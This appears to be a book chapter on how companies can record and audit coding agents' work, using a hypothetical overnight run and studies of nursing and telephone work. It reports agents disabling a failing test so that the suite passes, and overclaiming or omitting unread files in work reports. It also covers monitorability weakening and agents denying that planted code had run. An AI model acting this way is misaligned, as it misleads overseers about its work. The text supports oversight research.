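*Sorting Things Out* calls the work that such an effort still leaves out "doubly invisible". Before the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), a hospital administrator had no list of what nurses did, and anyone who thought about it would have known not to judge their work by the records. Once a list seems complete, the administrator can reasonably conclude that a nurse with few entries has done little. The supervising nurse is then worse off than before, because any work missing from the record now looks like work she didn't do.

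The argument is plausible, but Bowker and Star did not measure how administrators read the lists. There is some evidence that the omitted work was substantial. In *Nurses' use and delegation of indirect care interventions* (1996), 171 nurses answered questions about 26 kinds of indirect care and said they would not delegate most of them, though they had an interest in saying so.

Such omissions are also hard to find from inside the system. A classification comes with a promise that nothing vital will be lost from now on, which Bowker and colleagues point out is largely unverifiable. A critic needs records of something to show that it is missing, but the only records are of things the classification already covers.

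Ines's company is better placed than the hospitals were because it keeps the trajectories, so anyone who suspects that the record leaves something out can check it against the stored run. But the four-heading form still creates the problem for people who don't check. After reading four true entries, Ines may well think she has seen what happened overnight, whereas without a form she would know she hadn't.

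### The standard call

Categories can mislead a system's designers as well as the people who read its records. Michael Muller's study of telephone operators at US West is the clearest case, because his team counted what the standard category left out. The company had based its poor first design on a standard or "canonical" call, described by Nardi, in which a customer gives a place and a name and the operator looks up the number.

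For *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, Muller, Carr and colleagues (1995) filmed ten operators for an hour each, had them comment on their own tapes, and analysed 50 calls from each operator. In 53% of the calls the operator did at least one kind of "knowledge work", such as helping customers work out what they needed, and in 31% the operator did more than one kind. One operator heard a request for "Vialsystics" and asked whether the caller meant birth records, which are kept under vital statistics. Another, who needed to find the right court, asked, "Well, was it a moving violation?" In more than half of the calls, customers volunteered information beyond the place and the name, the only information that designers of automated systems had planned for.

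At a second office 700 miles away, the figure was 41% of 410 calls. The researchers scored those calls live, without recordings, and suspected that they had missed some of the subtler cases. The exact percentages also deserve some caution because US West's own staff did the research, the operators' union chose the ten operators who were filmed, and the researchers had to decide what counted as knowledge work. A stricter definition would have given lower figures, but only a much stricter one would have made the problem-solving rare.

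Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion about toll and assistance operators, who help customers place calls. They reported that these operators recognise each situation and carry out a routine, without solving problems. Models based on this account had predicted operators' performance very well. To investigate the disagreement, Muller and colleagues observed one of these operators for a morning. They found knowledge work in 38% of 128 calls, but in only 17% of the calls where the customer just needed a call put through. Their figures imply that it occurred in more than half of the rest. They suspect that the earlier models covered only the simple calls. One operator on one morning can't settle the matter, but their explanation fits both sets of results, because the models could have predicted simple calls accurately while leaving out much of the problem-solving.

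Muller (1999), in *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators*, concludes that invisibility is a property of the observer's perspective, not of the work itself. The redesign that followed his team's work with operators succeeded, which gives this conclusion some support. However, Nardi gives no figures for the improvement over the first prototype, and second prototypes often improve for other reasons, so the study of real calls may not explain all of the improvement.

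The four-heading form is built for a standard run, in which the agent finds a fault, repairs it and passes the tests. Many runs may be like that, and the form is adequate for them. The overnight run looks like one of them only because the form has nowhere to record how it differed.

### Four rules for an agent's record

The nurses and the operators suggest some rules for choosing better headings. These are inferences from studies of people, and they have no experiment with agents behind them:

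1. Keep a category for whatever does not fit.
2. Record coordination and repair.
3. State what the record leaves out.
4. Revise the categories from cases that people have reviewed.

Applied to the overnight run, they would change the record as follows.

| Event | Entry in the four-heading form | Entry under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the new plan to bear the charge | None | "Choices the request left open", once someone has added that heading |
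| It restarted the test database | None | "Recoveries" |
| It discarded its first repair | None | "Abandoned attempts", with the reason: yearly invoices broke |
| It used a subagent's list of similar places | None | "Work handed over", with "search method: not recorded" |
| It switched off the refund test | "All tests pass" | "Tests switched off or weakened", or a warning that nobody checked |

**A category for what does not fit.** Bowker and Star find residual categories, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", nearly everywhere, and suggest that their contents show what a scheme's designers valued. An agent's record needs a residual category because no one can list in advance everything an agent might do. If the company had no heading for recoveries, the database restart would go under "other", where someone could find it.

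The rule helps much less with the choice between the plans. The agent treated that choice as part of the repair, so it would have had no reason to put it under "other". The team that introduced a computerised NIC suspected nurses of a related habit, picking from the options already on the screen when they should have searched for the right one. To reduce the risk, a program could sort the tool calls and send whatever it cannot place to "other", but it would still file the changed comparison sign as an ordinary edit. A residual category is better at catching unusual actions than ordinary actions with unusual consequences, and it only helps if somebody reads it.

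**Coordination and repair.** This rule covers articulation work. It works best on the overnight run because it records the restart, the discarded repair and the handover to the subagent. NIC is a sensible guide to the level of detail. Ines needs one line recording that the agent dropped a repair because it broke yearly invoices, with a reference to the place in the trajectory but without the commands.

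The headings need precise definitions, though. An agent could truthfully describe switching off the refund test as a repair to the test system, and the change would then be listed as housekeeping, next to the database restart. The company should have a separate heading for any change that makes the tests check less, whether the agent deleted a test, skipped it or loosened its conditions. It should fill in that heading from the diff, so that the entry does not depend on the agent's description.

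**A statement of what is missing.** To address double invisibility, the record should show where it is incomplete. A blank under "Tests switched off or weakened" could mean that the agent left every test alone or that nobody looked, so the form should have a different entry for each case. "Not checked" would have given Ines a reason to open the diff. She can also see from "search method: not recorded" that the subagent's list of two places may be short because the search was poor, and that a colleague should search again.

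The weakness of this rule is that people can only list the omissions they know about. To find others, someone could pick a few stored trajectories at random every month, read them in full and note anything important that the record missed. Even a full trajectory has gaps. For example, it would show that the agent restarted a database, but probably not whether the restart interrupted a colleague's work.

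**Revision from reviewed cases.** The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) has changed a lot since its first edition. According to the University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview*, the eighth edition (2024) has 614 interventions, and indirect care now includes entries such as "Supply Chain Management". Nurses can propose new interventions or changes to existing ones, and a new edition appears about every four to six years.

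A company can revise its form much faster. If the accountant's question about the day of the switch leads someone to the comparison sign, the company should add "Choices the request left open" to the form and ask for it on every later run. The addition would come too late for Ines, which shows the limits of the whole approach. Of the five events, the pricing decision may matter most to customers, and it is the one the other three rules would probably have missed.

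Revising the categories also causes problems. Nurses at one NIC test site said that learning the new terms and the accompanying computer system made them feel they were going from experts to novices. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare one period with another. If the company adds a heading for disabled tests in March, the manager's chart will show a sudden rise in disabled tests that year, even if agents behave as before. The trajectories help here too, because the company can sort January's runs under March's headings before comparing them.

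Finally, it matters who approves changes to the categories. The Iowa team left out leech therapy because it might have embarrassed them, and a team whose agents look good on the manager's chart has a similar reason to leave out a category for disabled tests. It would be safer to give that decision to someone who has to deal with the incorrect refunds.

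## Recording what the agent did

At Ines's company, the entries under those headings would come from the stored trajectory, so the company needs to know what a trajectory contains and how far a reviewer can rely on each part of it.

### The structure of a trajectory

Luo and colleagues write a coding agent's trajectory as a sequence:

τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

The record starts with the user's request, u₀, followed by k rounds. Each round contains the agent's messages (m), its tool calls (c) and the tools' output, called observations (o). A call includes its arguments, such as the name of the file to edit. The agent's last message, m_final, summarises the work and the checks. In the overnight run, u₀ is what Ines typed at 6:30 and m_final is the six-sentence work report.

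The request shows what Ines asked for, but not what she would have wanted in a case she didn't foresee. The agent's messages, including the final one, are claims to verify. A tool call shows only what the agent tried to do. An observation is usually the best evidence of what happened, because a program other than the model produced it. But an agent that can edit the tests can change what the test program returns, so a reviewer has to read observations together with the calls that came before them.

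Luo and colleagues give an example of a message that turned out to be wrong. An agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Developers can register a "hook", their own conversion function for the library to call. Partway through, the agent wrote that its new code would still use these hooks. A second agent, reviewing the change, tested this claim by registering a hook that always returned 999. The library's existing method returned 999 and the new one returned 1, so the new code had bypassed the hook. The message was poor evidence about the code, but it gave the reviewer something specific to test.

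The order of the rounds matters too. A successful repair normally appears as a failed test, then an edit, then a passing test. The agent left the same sequence when it disabled the refund test instead of fixing the billing code, and a reviewer can only tell the difference from the edit's arguments.

### The fields a reviewable record needs

Several things that a reviewer will want have no place in the formula. It does not cover who set the task or what the agent had permission to do, and a subagent's whole session may appear as one call and one observation. A fuller record would have these fields:

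| Field | What it would settle about the overnight run |
|---|---|
| Who set the task | Which actions under Ines's account were hers and which were the agent's |
| Model, version and standing instructions | Which other runs to re-examine if this one turns out to be faulty |
| Permissions | Whether the agent had authority to restart the database |
| Every call, with its arguments and result | Which file the agent edited just before the tests passed |
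| Files read but not changed | Where the choice of the new plan came from, and whether the agent ever opened the refund code |
| Abandoned attempts | Why the first repair failed |
| Changes to tests | What "all tests pass" covers |
| Subagent sessions | How the subagent searched for similar places |
| Waits and handovers | What held the run up, and what one agent passed to another |
| Effects outside the files | The database restart, the customer tickets opened and any messages sent |

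This list is a judgment based on the cases so far, and nobody has tested whether reviewers who have all ten fields catch more mistakes. Some fields are much easier to fill than others. If the agent opens a file with a dedicated tool, the call includes the file's name, but if it runs a script that opens fifty files, the trajectory may contain only the command that started the script. To get a complete list of files read, the company would have to log file access on the rented machine itself.

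Research on groups of agents gives one reason to keep whole subagent sessions. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that agents lose context when they hand work to one another and that they treat compressed summaries as authoritative. One agent's claim should therefore carry enough evidence for the next agent, or a person, to check it. In a simulation of 8,000 tasks and a set of runs with real language models, arrangements copied from human teams often did worse when they added handovers that lost information. Liu presents these results as evidence about a mechanism, so they don't indicate how often real subagents mislead the agents that start them. But the results are consistent with the overnight run, in which the first agent accepted the subagent's list without checking it.

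### Why the surrounding software should write it

Ines could ask the agent to fill in all ten fields, but an agent that leaves the disabled test out of its summary can leave it out of a form too. It is better to have the harness write the record. The harness is the ordinary software that passes the model's calls to the tools and returns their output, so it handles every call whether or not the agent mentions it.

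*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) builds this division into how a system tracks tasks. An agent's statement that it has finished can move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready". Completing the task requires evidence observed by something other than the agent. Jarmak reports that, in a set of 1,750 trajectories, one model submitted work in all of its trials, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

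The harness can record an edit but not the reason for it, which has to come from the agent's messages. Each entry in the record should therefore name its source, so that a reviewer can quickly tell which parts rely on the agent's own account.

The record also needs protection from the agent. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't limit what the agent can reach. The same reasoning applies to logs. If the agent can delete files in the folder that holds the record, the company should move the record somewhere the agent can't write and let only the harness add to it.

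### A sample record of the overnight run

With these fields in place, the company might have had the following record. The run's details come first:

- **Requester:** Ines, at 18:30, from her own account
- **Model:** the name and version that the harness requested, and the same name and version in the provider's response
- **Permissions:** read and edit a copy of the code, run commands on the rented machine, read customer tickets, start subagents, open a pull request
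- **No permission to:** merge changes or contact customers

The events follow, with call numbers that lead back to the full trajectory.

| Time | Calls | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:34 | 3–9 | Read five customer tickets about double charges | Harness |
| 19:20 | 31 | Read the file that calculates charges, including an old comment about plan changes | Harness |
| 19:26 | 34 | Began first repair, with the new plan bearing the charge for the day of the switch. Reason given: the old comment | Edit: harness. Reason: agent's message |
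| 22:57 | 88 | Waited six minutes because the test database did not respond | Harness |
| 23:03 | 90 | Restarted the test database | Harness |
| 23:31 | 97–104 | **Failed attempt.** Four tests of yearly invoices failed, and the agent reversed its first repair | Test program, file history |
| 23:58 | 105–118 | Wrote second repair, with the same choice of plan | File history |
| 00:12 | 121 | **Started a subagent** to find other code that counts days the same way. Its session has 14 calls | Harness |
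| 00:29 | 121 | Subagent returned two places. All its searches were for one function name | Subagent's session |
| 00:40 | 126–139 | Corrected both places | File history |
| 01:15 | 160–183 | Refund test failed three times | Test program |
| 01:52 | 185 | Edited the refund test so that the test program skips it | File history |
| 01:55 | 186 | Ran the tests: 318 passed, 1 skipped | Test program |
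| 02:20 | 212 | Opened the pull request: 41 lines added and 12 removed in three files | Harness |
| – | – | Not recorded: whether the database restart interrupted anyone else's work | – |

Software could produce most of these rows without help from the agent. The subagent's row most clearly improves on what the company had. A search for one function name misses any code that counts days without that function, so a colleague now knows what the second search should look for. The row at 19:26 is the weakest, since the choice of plan appears there only because the agent happened to write about it. Shortening such a record further for a busy reviewer is a separate problem from collecting it.

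### What the current conventions cover

A company can use an existing format for these records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, publishes conventions for generative AI. These define common names for things such as the model, the tool and the type of error, so that one company's software can read another's records.

The basic unit is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes how the spans of a run form a tree, called a trace, with the agent's run at the top and a span beneath it for each model call and tool use. Coding agents already export some of this data. At the time of that post, VS Code Copilot produced full traces, OpenAI's Codex exported log events and measurements, and Claude Code had traces in beta. In October 2026, Anthropic also began a public beta of trace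 export from its developer platform, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December everything in it still had the status "Development", which means field names can change. For this reason, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises developers to keep to a fixed version of their recording software.

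For oversight, the default settings are a bigger problem than the unstable names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes a tool call's arguments and result optional and, by default, leaves instructions, inputs and outputs out of the record. With these defaults, the row at 01:52 would show only a time and the name of an editing tool, with no error. Ines would learn only that the agent had edited something and that the edit had worked.

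This default makes sense partly because the content is bulky and often sensitive, and Holloran adds that a company's tracing service probably has looser access controls than its database. Developers also use traces mainly to find slow or expensive calls, and the times and token counts (tokens are the units of text that models process) are often enough for that. A company that wants to review its agents also needs the content, and has to turn on content recording before the run because nobody can recover the content later.

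Even with every option on, some of the ten fields are missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in the version published before the move, has fields for the agent's name and version, the model requested and the model that responded. It has none for who set the task, what permissions the agent had, who approved a step, which files the agent read or which attempts it abandoned. The closest field to permissions is an optional list of the tools available to the agent, which would show that the agent could run commands but not whether it was allowed to restart a database.

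The company can add its own fields for all of these, but nobody outside the company will know what they mean, the same problem Iowa's nurses would have had with local labels. Shared labels don't guarantee that records can be compared either. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from earlier calls, whereas Anthropic's count leaves it out. OpenTelemetry's convention is to include it. If the company copies each provider's figure into the same field, a run on Anthropic's model that relies heavily on cached text will look far cheaper than it was.

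To save space, many systems keep only a sample of traces, and software often decides which to keep when a span starts, before anyone knows whether the run will matter. This suits performance work, because losing nine ordinary traces out of ten does little harm to an estimate of average speed. It is less suitable for accountability, because the accountant who asks about the day of the switch needs the record of one particular run. The company should therefore exempt agents' runs from sampling.

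### Storage and secrets

A full record can grow quickly. With each model call, the harness typically sends the conversation so far, and OpenTelemetry's optional input field holds everything sent. If the 212 calls in the overnight run came in separate rounds of equal length, the first round would appear in the input of 211 later calls, the second in 210, and so on. The record would contain 212 × 211 / 2 = 22,366 copied rounds, or about 105 times the length of the trajectory. Real runs repeat less because harnesses trim old material, but it still makes sense to store each message once and refer to it from the spans.

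OpenTelemetry recommends something similar for systems in daily use, partly for privacy: the span holds a reference, and the content goes into separate storage with its own access rules. Ines's manager could then see how long a run took and which tools it used without being able to read customers' tickets. How long the company keeps the content will depend partly on its legal duties, but a few weeks would be too short because the accountant asks about the work after three months.

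Some content should never be stored. The command that restarted the test database, for instance, might have included a password. OpenTelemetry provides for a hook, which here means a piece of the company's own code that can alter content before the software saves it. The company could use it to replace passwords and access keys with a marker such as "database password removed". A marker is better than a blank because it shows a reviewer what kind of content was removed.

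The repetition wastes storage and also makes secrets harder to remove. A password in a tool call can appear in the model's output, in the arguments of the tool's own span and in the input of every later call to the model. A filter that cleans only one of these places leaves the password readable in the others. Because the hook can change anything, a careless rule could remove the evidence along with the password. The company should prevent the agent from accessing the hook and record which version of the rules the hook applied.

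These precautions will sometimes fail, and somebody will find a customer's card number in a record that was supposed to be permanent. It is right to delete the number, but whoever does should note what kind of content they removed, when and why.

Jarmak's design also helps when the company changes its headings. The harness only adds to the original record. A separate program reads that record and writes a shorter one, noting which version of the program and of the headings it used. Because the original record stays intact, the company can sort January's runs under March's headings. If the company had rewritten January's records in place, anything it dropped would be lost.

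### Resuming a run without losing its history

Overnight runs get interrupted when a rented machine crashes or when the run stops at a checkpoint until Ines answers a question in the morning. The simplest way to continue is to start a fresh session with a summary of the work so far, but that summary could easily leave out the failed first repair. Harnesses also summarize the older part of a conversation when it grows too long for the model to take in. In both cases the agent can work from the summary, but the record should keep both the original and the summary so that a reviewer can see what information the agent still had when it made a later decision.

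Jarmak keeps each task separate from the attempts at it. If an attempt fails but can be retried, the harness starts a new attempt under the same task and keeps the earlier one in the history. OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier can help link the attempts if the company's software carries it from one session to the next.

Actions that affect outside systems are difficult to recover from the record. Suppose the agent had permission to issue refunds, and the machine crashed just after it sent one. The trajectory would contain a call with no observation, so the replacement agent couldn't tell from it whether the customer had received the money. It might pay the customer twice by sending the refund again, or leave them unpaid by skipping it. In Jarmak's design, the harness records the intention and gives the operation a unique identifier before sending anything. The replacement then retries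 with the same identifier, which the payment system has to recognise and either return the earlier result or require a person to resolve the matter. Until one of those happens, the correct entry in the record is "outcome unknown".

A machine can also appear to have failed when it has only lost its connection. If the company starts a replacement, two agents may end up working on the same task, and the first cannot detect that it has been replaced. Jarmak proposes numbering each assignment and having the protected system refuse changes that carry an old number. Keeping that number in the record lets a reviewer see which of the two agents made each change.

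These are engineering designs. Jarmak's book draws on 164 scholarly works as well as practitioners' accounts, but Jarmak warns that the strength of the evidence varies by topic. Jarmak also had very large code bases in mind. A small company whose agents can only edit a copy of the code can manage with less, since repeating an edit to a copy does little damage.

### What visible reasoning adds

Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they act. This reasoning can show a reviewer things that tool calls can't. If the agent had written that the refund test "looks outdated, so skipping it is safe", Ines would know which assumption to check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning offers an unusual opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. The paper also calls the method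 imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods.

Visible reasoning in a record is the same kind of evidence as any other message from the agent. It can be wrong about the code, as the message about hooks was, and a model may make decisions without writing them down. The agent may have had a reason for skipping the refund test even if its reasoning never mentions the test.

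Recent findings make it riskier to depend on this source. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from measures it calls imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

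The company should still store whatever reasoning it can get, marked as the agent's own account, and make sure the rest of the record is adequate without it. The sample record mostly meets this standard. If someone deleted all of the agent's messages and reasoning, the record would still show the restart, the failed repair, the subagent's searches and the skipped test, because other software recorded them. But Ines would lose the agent's stated reason for charging the switch day to the new plan, which is the only sign in the record that the agent made a choice there.

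## Checking the agent's report against the record

Even with a full record stored, Ines will start with the agent's six-sentence report above the diff. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal for long tasks. Developers hand over the work and come back to a report, and an agent that resumes the task later relies on notes from the earlier session. If the first reader misses a false statement, the next person or agent will probably build on it without retracing the work.

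A developer who sits with an agent catches many of these statements. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Most episodes had no visible resolution. Of those that did, 91.49% took explicit pushback from the developer, and the agent corrected itself in only 2.99%. Ines's agent wrote its report at two in the morning, when nobody was there to push back.

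### Overclaims, omissions and admissions

An overclaim is a statement in a work report that the agent's own trajectory contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. An agent that leaves work undone commits an omission if it doesn't mention the gap and makes an admission if it tells the user. These terms describe the report, not the quality of the work, so an agent can repair a fault perfectly and still overclaim about how it did so, or fail and report the failure accurately.

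Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench to count all three. It has five scenarios, and in each the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of a company's infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
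- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks, based on its backlog (519 files)

The agents were prompted to report how they had scoped their review, without pressure to exaggerate. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Every scenario was small enough for each proprietary model to read all the files at once. Each model ran each scenario 20 times, except for three scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to attempt, for a total of 1,140 runs.

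A program checked whether an agent had covered the whole collection. It first listed the lines that occur in only one file, then counted a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in tool output that reached the agent or one of its subagents. A file name in a search result was not enough. This standard is generous, because in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

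Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then classified the report from each of these runs by comparing it with the list of untouched files. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each scenario to see what the agents missed.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, with an admission | 152 | 76.8% |
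| Incomplete, with an omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, with an overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions "misleading". Together they make up 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%. Every model misled the user in most of the runs it did not complete, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some of the overclaims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Omissions could be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 admitted in one run that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

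Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The main reason is probably that they had read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew that somebody still had to look. Even agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects, so a true claim of full coverage does not guarantee a good review.

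The classification of reports is less certain than the count of files, because it depends on how a model interprets the agent's wording. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, the model gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the reports, though it could be consistently wrong. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

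### What a report without gaps is worth

Suppose a user of one of these agents receives a review that mentions no gaps. The table gives the chance that the agent skipped something. If none of the 366 complete runs disclosed a gap, the reports without one came from those runs and the 622 misleading ones:

622 / (366 + 622) = 622 / 988 ≈ 63%

So about 63% of the reports that disclosed no gap came from incomplete runs. The share would be higher if some agents that touched every file did disclose a gap, perhaps because they had only skimmed some files. Since 67.9% of all runs were incomplete, the user could have put the chance of an incomplete run at 67.9% before opening the report. The user therefore learns almost nothing about whether the agent finished from a report that discloses no gap.

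Agents also make false claims of completion in work other than file reviews. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding agents build other agents, and found that both the coding agents and the agents they delivered claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this.

The 63% figure may not carry over to other work. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to strain a thorough reviewer, with large collections and evidence scattered across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. There were only five scenarios, and running them more times would not add new kinds of task.

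The figure also depends heavily on how often agents finish. If agents completed a task 95% of the time and 80.4% of the incomplete runs were still misleading, misleading reports would make up about 4% of all runs. A report that mentioned no gaps would then have only about a 4% chance of coming from an incomplete run. Users could rely on the reports far more, even though the agents would be no more honest about their gaps. Ines's repair changed three files and did not require the agent to read hundreds, so 63% is probably too pessimistic for most of it. The search for other code that counts days the same way is closer to what OverclaimBench measures.

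That search was a subagent's job, and Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of subagents separately. They did 1,200 more runs with six of the models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete runs fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the runs that stayed incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

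Agents finished much more often with subagents, so readers of their reports were better off. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance that a report mentioning no gaps came from an incomplete run fell from about 52% to 31%. But the remaining gaps were harder to find, because fewer agents pointed them out.

### Reports from everyday work

OverclaimBench tests one kind of claim on tasks written for the purpose, while Yang and colleagues examined all kinds of claims in real work. They sampled reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the trajectory before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or that went beyond what the record established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 162 reports, 100 contained more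 than one unfaithful claim.

To find out what unfaithful claims look like, they used a separate set of 339, taken from the sessions that Tang and colleagues had studied. In each case a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded or corrected it. The claims fell into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

| Category | Share | A case | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
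| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository | Which required result did a check establish, and under what conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held ten | What does the output itself show? |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed silent audio on one component, though no test had isolated it | What rules out the other causes? |
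| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new release as healthy on the basis of a health check of the old one | Does the evidence belong to this version? |

This set includes only claims that users noticed, so the shares probably understate errors that are hard to notice. The cases are still instructive because many of them involve real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests, so a reviewer who asked only whether it had been working, or whether the tests had passed, would have been satisfied.

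Once a user challenged a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. Some very long cases raised the averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. The times include the agent's responses and the commands it ran, but not the user's reading and thinking, so the user may have spent longer. The figures also cover only claims that were challenged during the session, and Ines would have a harder time sorting one out in three months, with the accountant waiting.

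Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents with the code changes. Their formula assessed whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the types of file it mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. It rated only 406 pull requests (1.7%) as highly inconsistent. The researchers also classified 432 partly or clearly inconsistent pull requests by hand. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was the "phantom change", where the agent describes a change that is not in the diff.

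The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%, even for the kind of mismatch the formula looks for. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the formula caught only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. More importantly, a formula that compares a description with a diff can only detect coarse mismatches. Ines's pull request would probably pass, because the agent mentioned tests and did change test files.

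Gong and colleagues also found that developers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This difference is weak evidence that reviewers notice false descriptions, because 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those. The researchers' advice that reviewers look for empty diffs and labels such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) suggests that some of these pull requests were unfinished drafts, which developers would have rejected however they were described.

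Of the three figures, 37.24% is the closest to what Ines's company might expect, because it comes from ordinary work and a comparison with the full trajectory. But the estimate is based on public repositories whose developers agreed to share their logs, and private companies may use agents differently.

### Checking claim by claim

A reviewer who has the record can check a report in three steps:

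1. Split the report into claims that the record could confirm or refute.
2. For each claim, find the tool output that bears on it. The agent's other messages don't count.
3. Mark the claim *supported*, *contradicted* or *unsupported*. The last mark means that nothing in the record settles it.

The first step takes some care because one sentence often combines an action with its result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, recommend matching each action to the tool call that performed it and each result to a call that verified it. In one of their cases, an agent reported that all tests passed, though during the session it had only searched through the test files and never run them.

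The report from the overnight run can be reduced to four claims. Ines can check them using the sample record and only a few of the 212 calls.

| Claim | What the record shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A function counted the day of the switch under both plans | The old code, which the agent read at call 31, adds the day to both | Supported |
| The agent corrected the function | The edit is in the file history (calls 105–118), but the refund test then failed three times (calls 160–183) | Unsupported |
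| It added a test for the fault | The new test is in the diff and passed at call 186 | Supported |
| All tests pass | 318 passed and one was skipped (call 186), because the agent had switched off the failing refund test (call 185) | Contradicted |

The second claim combines an action and a result. The agent certainly edited the function, but "corrected" means the function now works. The refund test may have failed because it was out of date or because the edit broke refunds, and the record doesn't show which. When the parts of a claim deserve different marks, it is safer to give the whole claim the weaker one.

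Ines could reasonably want more evidence for the third claim. A test for a fault should fail on the old code and pass on the new, but the record has no run of this test on the old code. She can run it there herself. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Needs in Code Review* that reviewers should be able to see whether each check belongs to the project's own tests or is a script the agent wrote. An agent that misunderstands a fault can easily write a test that repeats the misunderstanding.

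A developer who reads "all tests pass" takes it to cover the tests that were there the day before. One of those had failed every time until the agent disabled it, so the fourth claim is misleading even though every test that ran did pass. A claim should be judged by what its reader will reasonably take it to mean. If the agent had written "318 tests pass, and I skipped the refund test because it was failing", its report on the same run would have contained a supported claim and an admission, and Ines would have known what to do next.

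Even with all four marks, Ines doesn't know that the agent restarted a database, chose which plan bears the charge, or relied on a search for a single function name. Checking claims only tests what the agent mentioned, and agents mention little. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports in 5,115 coding sessions referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims. Most of these omissions are unavoidable, because a report that covered every action would be as long as the log.

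Some of what agents leave out does matter, however. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders containing a planted file with the same name as a software library, so a program could run the planted code instead of the library. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents showed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the planted code had run, although independent logs showed that it had, 19 times in one case.

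Ines therefore also needs to start from the record and check it against the report. She doesn't have to do this for every action, because the headings her company chose for its records cover the events most likely to change her decision. For each entry under those headings, she can ask whether the agent mentioned it and, if not, whether she would have merged the change knowing about it.

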